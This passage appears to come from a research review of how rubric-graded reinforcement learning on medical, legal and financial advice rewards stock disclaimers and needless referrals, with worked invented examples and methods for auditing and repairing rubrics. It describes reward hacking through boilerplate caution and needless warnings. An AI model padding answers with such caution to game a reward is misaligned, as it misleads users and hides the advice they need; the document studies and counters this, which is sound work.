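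Disclaimer farming would look like this, since a model can add disclaimers without knowing any more law. But Grok 4 Fast came second on legal accuracy, so its disclaimers were hardly making up for poor legal knowledge. It may have described the limits of its advice more carefully.

The way PRBench scores categories makes the result still harder to interpret. Some categories in a task contain only negative criteria, so the researchers adjusted the formula:

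**category score = (points earned − lowest possible points) ÷ (highest possible points − lowest possible points)**

Suppose the disclosure category for one task has a criterion worth +4 for a disclaimer and another worth −8 for misleading advice. Totals can range from −8 to 4, and the category score rescales them to run from 0 to 1. An answer that avoids the misleading advice but has no disclaimer earns 0 points, for a category score of 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Adding the disclaimer raises the score to 1. A model could therefore lead the category by adding disclaimers, by avoiding misleading advice, or both. Finding out which would require reading the answers and separating the marks for each kind of criterion.

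### A legal example

In a hypothetical case, a company with 300 employees dismisses a 56-year-old sales manager and gives his accounts to a 31-year-old colleague. The company offers the manager $20,000 if he signs a severance agreement by tomorrow evening. The agreement waives all his claims against the company, including any for age discrimination. He asks a chatbot whether he should sign.

US law protects him from this kind of pressure. When an employer dismisses one worker aged 40 or over, the worker can validly give up an age discrimination claim in a severance agreement only if he had at least 21 days to consider the offer. He also has seven days after signing to change his mind.

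The boilerplate answer is "Severance agreements are binding contracts, and employment law varies from state to state. This is general information and not legal advice. You should have a qualified lawyer review the agreement before you sign."

The expert answer reads, "Don't sign tomorrow. You may have an age discrimination claim, because a much younger colleague took over your accounts, and signing would give it up. Federal law gives you at least 21 days to consider the offer. Ask for that time in writing today, and have an employment lawyer tell you what the claim is worth before you accept $20,000."

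| Criterion | Value | Boilerplate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that he is entitled to at least 21 days to consider the offer | +9 | 0 | 9 |
| Explains that signing would give up a possible age discrimination claim | +7 | 0 | 7 |
| Advises having a lawyer review the agreement | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| States that the answer is not legal advice | +4 | 4 | 0 |
| Notes that employment law varies between states | +3 | 3 | 0 |
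| **Total** | **28** | **12** | **21** |

The boilerplate answer scores 12 ÷ 28, or 0.43, without telling the man anything about his agreement. Even its best sentence, which advises him to consult a lawyer, may tell him nothing new, because the same federal law requires the company to give him that advice in writing.

The expert answer scores highest, at 0.75. Adding the two missing stock sentences would raise its score to 1.00, even though the note about state law could distract the man asking from the federal rule that protects him. Training on this reward would therefore encourage even a model that already knows the law to add the stock sentences.

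### A financial example

In another invented case, a woman has sold her house and will need the $200,000 in eight months to buy a flat. She believes bonds are safe and asks whether to put the money into a long-term government bond fund until then.

The boilerplate answer is "Bonds are generally considered lower risk than shares, but all investments carry risk and past performance does not guarantee future results. Consider your goals, time horizon and risk tolerance, and speak to a financial adviser before investing."

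The expert answer is "No, because you need the money in eight months. The fund's price falls when interest rates rise. If long-term rates went up by one percentage point, a fund like this could lose about 15%, or $30,000 of your money. I would use an insured savings account or a Treasury bill that matures before you buy."

| Criterion | Value | Boilerplate | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the fund loses value when interest rates rise | +8 | 0 | 8 |
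| Gives a realistic estimate of the possible loss | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Suggests a safer place for the money until she buys | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| Warns against the fund because she needs the money in eight months | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **24** | **0** | **24** |

Every criterion here depends on the woman's plans or on the fund she asked about, so the boilerplate earns no points. The second criterion also covers the size of the risk, which Hesai's warning left out. The woman already knows that investments can lose money, but she probably doesn't know that a government bond fund could cost her $30,000 in eight months.

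The score still depends on the grader. A careless grader might accept "all investments carry risk" for the first criterion and "consider your time horizon" for the last. The boilerplate would then score 12 ÷ 24, or 0.50, which is more than the legal boilerplate received from an accurate grader.

The two examples differ because of how their criteria are worded, which follows PRBench's two definitions. A legal rubric could be as specific as the financial one, and a financial rubric could give points for stating that past performance doesn't guarantee future results.

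### Training on legal and financial rubrics

At least one experiment, by Plesner and colleagues, has used PRBench for training, and answers more than doubled in length. The researchers couldn't tell useful detail from padding, so their results don't show whether the models learned to add disclaimers.

The medical experiments give some reason to expect it, because nothing about the way GRPO reinforces stock phrases is specific to medicine.

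The size of the effect could be very different in law, just as the effect of additive scoring varied between fields. The outcome would depend on how many points stock disclaimers can earn and how often the model already writes them.

Professionals wrote PRBench's rubrics, which cover only 1,100 tasks, while Mahmoud and colleagues used thousands of machine-written rubrics. A developer who wanted to train on legal or financial advice at that scale would probably need a model to write most of the rubrics. Those rubrics might contain more generic caution criteria than PRBench's, because "recommends consulting a lawyer" is easy to write without knowing the details of the user's case, such as an approaching deadline.

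A more direct test would be to train a model on PRBench and compare its gains on disclosure with its gains on accuracy. If disclosure improved much faster, a lawyer could check whether the added warnings still fit when moved to other answers. If they did, that would be good evidence of disclaimer farming.

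## How reviewers can find and remove unearned points for caution

A reviewer can find many unearned points for caution before anyone trains a model on a rubric. The reviewer needs a sample of the rubric's questions, some deliberately poor answers and a few experts.

In an invented case, a healthy 40-year-old man has hurt his back moving house. He tells a chatbot that he has taken sixteen 500 mg paracetamol tablets in the past 24 hours and feels fine, and he asks whether he can take two more. The daily maximum for an adult is eight. He should stop and go to an emergency department, because this much can damage the liver and he may feel well for a day or more before symptoms appear. His question comes with this rubric, also invented:

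| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells him to take no more tablets today | 6 |
| Explains that this dose can damage his liver | 6 |
| Advises seeking medical advice | 4 |
| Includes a warning about painkillers | 2 |
| States that the answer doesn't replace professional advice | 2 |
| **Total** | **20** |

### Scoring boilerplate on its own

The reviewer first writes a text that would fit any question about painkillers, without looking at the sampled questions. An example is "Everyone's situation is different. All painkillers carry risks. This is general information and not a substitute for professional advice. Please consult your doctor or pharmacist."

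This text meets the last three criteria and scores 8 out of 20, or 0.40. All eight points are unearned because the text contains nothing about the man or his tablets. The reviewer repeats the test on every question in the sample and lists the criteria that gave points.

A person then rechecks the marks to separate bad criteria from bad grading. Suppose the grader also accepts "All painkillers carry risks" as an explanation of liver damage. The text now scores 14 of 20 points, or 0.70. Eight of those points come from the rubric's wording and six from the grader's mistake, so rewriting the rubric may not remove those six.

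Published scores for boilerplate-only answers on HealthBench or PRBench are hard to find. *RubricRAG* (2026) describes a related test with deliberately bad answers. The researchers gave a model a HealthBench question and criteria from other, randomly chosen questions, and had it write an answer to fit those criteria. They then checked whether graders using the question's own rubric preferred a good answer to the bad one. The bad answers may be full of specific medical facts relevant only to another patient, so a rubric that gives them low scores could still reward boilerplate.

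### Adding boilerplate to good and bad answers

Next, the reviewer adds the same text to the end of a good answer and a dangerous one.

| Answer | Alone | With boilerplate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't take any more, and go to an emergency department now. Sixteen tablets in a day is twice the maximum and can damage your liver even while you feel well." | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| "Yes, two more are fine if you leave four hours between doses." | 0.00 | 0.40 | +0.40 |

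The boilerplate raises the dangerous answer's score more, because the good answer already includes a referral. Neither score should change. Even the smaller gain would teach a model that already gives the right advice to add needless sentences.

The reviewer should also try putting the boilerplate at the start of the answer, where it delays the urgent advice and ought to lower the score. A paraphrase of each answer serves as a control, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, showing how much the score changes when the meaning stays the same. The reviewer can also use Fan and Yoon's deletion test, because if the score doesn't drop when the key advice is deleted, it can't depend on that advice.

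### Changing one decisive fact

Now suppose the man has taken six tablets instead of sixteen. He doesn't need a doctor. Two more tablets would bring him to the daily maximum, so he can take them if his last dose was at least four hours ago.

The reviewer gives the model two versions of a question, one in which a man with an injured back has taken six tablets and one in which he has taken sixteen. They run each version several times, because the model's answers vary by chance, and mark the sentences that earned points for caution. If "Please consult your doctor or pharmacist" earns four points in both versions, those points don't depend on the dose. The reviewer can also change an irrelevant fact as another control, such as how the man hurt his back, which should leave the caution the same.

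A reviewer can also compare the rubrics for the two versions without running a model. Fan and Yoon label each criterion by whether it stays the same, requires a different answer, changes in importance, stops applying or starts to apply when the fact changes. With six tablets, the liver warning stops applying and the advice about further tablets changes from no to yes. The disclaimer and the general warning stay the same.

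A caution criterion that stays the same in every version of a question probably rewards boilerplate, but an expert should check it before removing it. For instance, advice to check cold remedies for paracetamol names a specific danger and is useful in more than one version.

### Including cases where a referral is wrong

The six-tablet version needs its own rubric. It might give six points for saying that two more tablets are within the daily maximum, give four for stating the interval between doses, and deduct five for referring him to a doctor about the dose. The boilerplate alone then scores −5 ÷ 10, or −0.50. Adding it to a perfect answer lowers the score from 1.00 to 0.50.

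A referral can also be wrong for the person asking. A hospital pharmacist who wants to confirm the maximum dose learns nothing from "ask your pharmacist", and a patient who writes that she will see her surgeon this afternoon doesn't need advice to make an appointment.

Experts have to judge whether a referral was needless by what the chatbot could have known at the time, not by how the case turned out. The referral threshold can justify a referral even if the patient turns out to be well.

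### Asking experts without the rubric

Finally, the reviewer shows experts pairs of answers that differ only in the boilerplate, in random order and without the rubric. The experts choose the answer they would rather give the patient and mark any sentence they would cut. If they regularly cut a sentence that the rubric rewards, the rubric gives points for something they don't value. If they keep it, the points may be deserved.

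This step needs human judges, because language models often favour longer answers and might prefer the version with the boilerplate. Mahmoud and colleagues used such models for their comparison without a rubric. The judges also need a question that doesn't depend on the rubric. Lv and colleagues had people compare 250 pairs of answers, and the people preferred those from the researchers' own method in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But they were judging how well the answers fitted the rubric, so the result can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

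Reviewers should repeat the audit during training, taking the boilerplate from the sentences the model now repeats most often. Boilerplate written beforehand will miss phrases the model has since learned.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check for use during training that takes fewer resources, the self-internalization gap. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The gap correlated closely with the scores of their three-model panel (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, which was a sign to stop training. With the strong grader, it kept narrowing to the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap can therefore help reviewers detect a weak grader, but not a rubric that rewards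 needless caution.

### Rewriting vague criteria

The most direct repair is to rewrite a vague criterion so that it specifies the trigger, the action and the time. For example, "Advises seeking medical advice" becomes "Tells him to go to an emergency department now, because he has taken more than eight tablets in a day". The reviewer raises this criterion from four points to eight and deletes the two criteria for a general warning and a disclaimer, so the maximum is still 20. The reviewer also adds a four-point deduction for responses in which the emergency advice first appears after the second sentence.

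| Text | Original rubric | Repaired rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate alone | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Dangerous answer with boilerplate | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Good answer | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Good answer, boilerplate at the end | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Good answer, boilerplate at the start | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Boilerplate at the end of a good answer now has no effect on the score, so training on that score doesn't encourage a model to start adding it, or to stop if it already does.

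This repair resembles key-feature scoring, which gives credit only for the critical step. When Lv and colleagues used a similar rewrite in training, it raised the average benchmark score of both models they tested. However, their benchmarks are also rubric tests, and the experiment did not examine caution separately.

Rewriting a criterion takes expert time. The new one has several parts, and graders often give full points to an answer that meets only one of them, so "see a doctor, because that's a lot of tablets" may still earn all eight points. Good advice can also miss out on points if the criterion is narrow. If calling a poisons helpline immediately would be just as safe where the man lives, that advice should earn the points too.

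### Penalties for needless referrals and buried advice

Adding a penalty can discourage caution, whereas rewriting a criterion only stops rewarding it. But the penalty works only while some of the model's answers avoid that caution. If every answer to the six-tablet question sends the man to a doctor, the penalty lowers every score equally and cancels out.

A penalty also fails if the answer can earn the points back elsewhere. Ryu and colleagues gained little from adding penalties to an ordinary summed score. A penalty for a needless referral should therefore exceed what the same sentence can earn under other criteria. A failure clause like ProRubric's cancels a whole group of points, so other points in the group can't make up for the fault.

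A penalty's wording matters as much as its size. In one example from Fan and Yoon, a penalty for overstating a study's findings rose from 6 points to 8, and their system rewrote it to name the claims that the study didn't support. A heavier penalty for "excessive caution" would still leave the grader to guess what counts as excessive, while a specific criterion such as "Refers him to a doctor about the dose" is easier to mark.

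Penalizing needless referrals takes more work than penalizing buried advice. An expert has to decide for each question whether a referral would be wrong, but for buried advice the grader only has to identify the sentence that gives it, and a program can then find its position.

### MetaRubric

Fan and Yoon developed MetaRubric to stop graders from awarding points for missing content. For each criterion, the grader gives three scores between 0 and 1. Satisfaction measures whether the answer correctly fulfils the requirement, coverage whether the required information or action is there at all, and support whether the allowed evidence backs it up. The criterion earns only the lowest of the three:

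**credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)**

A lenient grader might give the answer "All painkillers carry risks" 0.6 for satisfying the liver criterion. If it also gives 0 for coverage, because the answer never mentions the liver, the answer gets no credit. An answer that puts the daily maximum at twelve tablets covers the question but gets no credit because the number is wrong.

The method also caps the rubric score at the grader's rating of how well evidence supports the answer as a whole. The training program then multiplies the capped score by (1 + *Q*) ÷ 2, where *Q* is the lowest of the answer's ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. A padded answer with a *Q* of 0.4 keeps 70% of its points.

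A separate reader model provides a check that doesn't depend on the grader. The reader, the small model Qwen3-1.7B, is given only the answer and uses it to respond to multiple-choice questions about the case. One question might be when the man should go to hospital: now, tomorrow, only if he feels ill, or not at all. "Please consult your doctor" doesn't indicate which option is correct. For training, Fan and Yoon kept only questions that the reader got wrong without seeing an answer. The reader's score has a weight of 0.3 in the reward, and the rubric score has a weight of 1.

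Training uses paired prompts like the two paracetamol cases. In the published HealthBench settings, the model writes eight answers to each version, the grader scores each answer against the rubric for its version, and GRPO compares all 16 together. A model that ignores the changed fact should lose points on at least one version. But if one version is much easier, even mediocre answers to it will tend to beat the shared average.

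Between stages of training, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often. It also proposes clearer wording. A revision takes effect only if it brings the grader's judgements closer to the reference judgements on 20 held-out cases and passes a reviewing model's check that the requirement hasn't changed.

MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, by 6.00 to 20.40 points over ordinary GRPO. On HealthBench Hard's accuracy criteria, the gain was 2.46 to 3.19 points. The table also includes Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and has none of MetaRubric's checks.

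| Test and model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PubMedQA** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.40 | 76.60 | 78.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00 | 76.40 | 76.80 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.60 | 70.80 | 72.00 |
| **HealthBench Hard, accuracy** | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

The PubMedQA result is good evidence of better answers, because a disclaimer earns no points on that benchmark. But Dr. GRPO achieved at least 70% of every gain in the table, and beat MetaRubric in one case. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less may be chance. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered the smaller Qwen model's HealthBench Hard score by 1.22 points, which is a better estimate of what those checks contribute.

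Fan and Yoon don't report how much Vacuous Credit remained after training with MetaRubric, so their results don't directly show that the method reduces disclaimer farming.

The method takes a lot of work, because each question needs a second version with its own rubric, each criterion needs three scores, and the reader needs a bank of questions. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers, proposed the revisions, reviewed them and supplied the reference judgements, so a mistake it makes consistently could pass every check. The final rubric also helped little by itself. When Fan and Yoon trained the smaller Qwen model on it from the start, its gain over the untrained model on HealthBench Hard was only 5% of the gain with MetaRubric. They suggest the revisions helped because they matched the errors the model was making at each stage.

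### Adjusting scores for length

A simpler fix is to take points away from long answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* compares each answer's length with the median length of ten models' answers, which is 1,151 characters for its standardised cases. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them. Any safety-critical error still reduces the score to zero, however short the answer is.

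Length adjustment can reverse a result, as it did when NAVER compared additive scoring with a holistic rating. It is also easy to automate, because it only requires counting characters. But it treats all characters alike. The four stock sentences about painkillers total under 200 characters, so the eight points they earn could easily outweigh a small length penalty.

Short answers can also leave out what the patient needs. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system tuned for HealthBench Professional, a companion benchmark that penalises length. Among 525 of the system's answers, those under 2,000 characters scored lowest on the rubric, averaging 0.47, because they left out required content. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68. The developers then instructed the system to cut filler but never doses, time limits or warning signs. A length adjustment without a similar safeguard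 could remove the liver warning along with the disclaimer.

### Changing the rubric during training

A model can easily learn a stock phrase when the same criteria reward it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a different random part of each rubric at each step, usually 30% or 50% of the criteria. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

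One study trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score the results. With all criteria included, the largest model's HealthBench Hard score peaked at 31.2 and then averaged 28.2 over steps 400 to 600. With half of the criteria left out, it peaked at 31.5 and averaged 30.1. The gain in science was larger, from 50.4 to 57.4. Leaving out 60% lowered the medical average to 27.7, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

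Dropout thus slowed the decline more than it raised the best score. The training grader still credited 37.2% of the medical criteria against the stronger grader's judgement, compared with 40.4% without dropout. The method also seems limited mathematically, because random dropout shrinks the influence of all criteria equally on average, and GRPO's scaling cancels the shrinkage. A stock referral therefore still earns reward on average, although less reliably from step to step.

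Near-duplicates weaken the method further. If two criteria both reward a referral and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a block, which raised the medical scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is uncertain, because ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in an earlier pair of runs with the same settings. Neither version needs extra grading. However, a criterion for urgent care is as likely to be dropped as one for a disclaimer unless the developer exempts it. The researchers suggest such exemptions but did not test them.

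Developers can also add criteria during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a model compared answers from the current version of the model being trained with answers from an earlier version. It turned important differences into about eight new criteria per question, and was instructed to separate helpful answers from those that game the rubric. Some of the new criteria penalised excessive detail and long lists. If answers to the paracetamol question began to open with three general warnings, this process could add a criterion penalising those warnings.

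The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 46.4% with the fixed human-written rubrics to 55.0%. After adjustment for length, it rose less, from 28.0% to 31.5% for the better of two versions. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the win rate rose from 52.4% to 56.5%. These experiments did not cover medicine, law or finance.

NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* describes a gain of 12.47 points on HealthBench Hard, a medical benchmark, from training on fixed rubrics, and a further 3.07 from continued training with rubrics written during the process. Neither figure is adjusted for length, so the gains may partly reflect longer answers. New criteria also require many more model calls, and they affect training without an expert approving them first.

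### Making one criterion depend on another

Lv and colleagues reduce the points for a criterion when the answer fails another criterion that the first depends on. They also let a condition determine whether a criterion applies. For example, a penalty for omitting a statement of medical uncertainty would apply only if the answer gives clinical advice. In the paracetamol case, points for a general warning could depend on whether the answer advises going to hospital, so the dangerous answer would gain little from its boilerplate.

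Besides improving HealthBench scores, the method raised the smaller model's score on the legal benchmark PLawBench from 68.4 to 75.2. Rewiring the connections at random left the HealthBench score slightly below that of a simple sum, so the connections have to be right. People who checked a sample of 180 connections judged 91.7% valid, but did not look for missing ones. Once a model has mapped the connections, the calculation takes about four milliseconds per answer. The method can't help if the rubric never asks for the decisive advice, and it doesn't stop a good answer from earning points for a needless disclaimer.

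### Whether repairs would suppress useful warnings

The main objection to these repairs is that a model penalised for needless caution may also drop warnings that people need. Chatbots already understate some emergencies, and one missed liver injury can do more harm than many wasted appointments. *MDIA* shows that pressure for brevity can remove required content. Lv and colleagues found a similar problem with a strict rule, which preserved only 23.1% of the credit that answers deserved on human-labelled cases, compared with 64.8% under their softer rule.

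The objection is a good reason not to penalise all caution. Most of the changes to the paracetamol rubric only remove points for stock phrases, and the repaired version gives more points than before for the urgent referral. A rubric should penalise a referral only where several experts have independently judged it wrong. Where they disagree, as physicians often do when a conversation lacks important facts, the rubric can reward asking for the missing facts without penalising the referral.

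That still doesn't guarantee safety, because a model trained on many six-tablet questions might learn to reassure everyone who asks about paracetamol. Only a test that includes both safe and dangerous doses can detect this.

### Reporting needless and missed warnings together

Reviewers should therefore report two rates for every repair. The missed-warning rate is the share of cases that need a warning but don't get an adequate one. "Consult your doctor or pharmacist" counts as a miss for the man who took sixteen tablets, because it doesn't tell him to go now. If boilerplate like this counted as adequate, a model could lower the rate by adding it. The needless-warning rate is the share of cases that don't need a warning but get one.

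These results are invented, with 500 cases of each kind. The last column estimates the total harm among 1,000 users, assuming that 20 of them need a warning, a needless warning does 1 unit of harm, and a missed warning does 200.

| Version | Missed warnings | Needless warnings | Harm per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 20% | 60% | 1,388 |
| More stock referrals | 20% | 90% | 1,682 |
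| Referral penalties only | 32% | 15% | 1,427 |
| Rewritten criteria and penalties | 14% | 35% | 903 |

A repair counts as an improvement if at least one rate falls and the other doesn't rise by more than chance would explain. Only the last version passes. With referral penalties alone, the model avoids many needless warnings but misses more emergencies, so it may have become less cautious without getting better at telling the cases apart. Its total harm is close to the original's only because serious cases are rare in this example. If 50 of the 1,000 users needed a warning, the repair would raise total harm from 2,570 units to 3,342.

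The test has to be large enough to detect these differences. With 500 cases of each kind, a fall in missed warnings from 20% to 14% is unlikely to be due to chance, but with 100 it easily could be. The cases should also be ones the reviewer did not use when repairing the rubric.

Some developers reject changes that improve only the overall score. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a round of training that raised a medical model's HealthBench Professional score from 0.503 to 0.601, but the developers discarded the round because the score on a subset of degraded cases fell by 0.252. They then removed boilerplate based on chart templates from the training data, added cleaner examples and shortened the training, and the overall score reached 0.634. Because they made the three changes at once, the result doesn't show how much removing the boilerplate helped.
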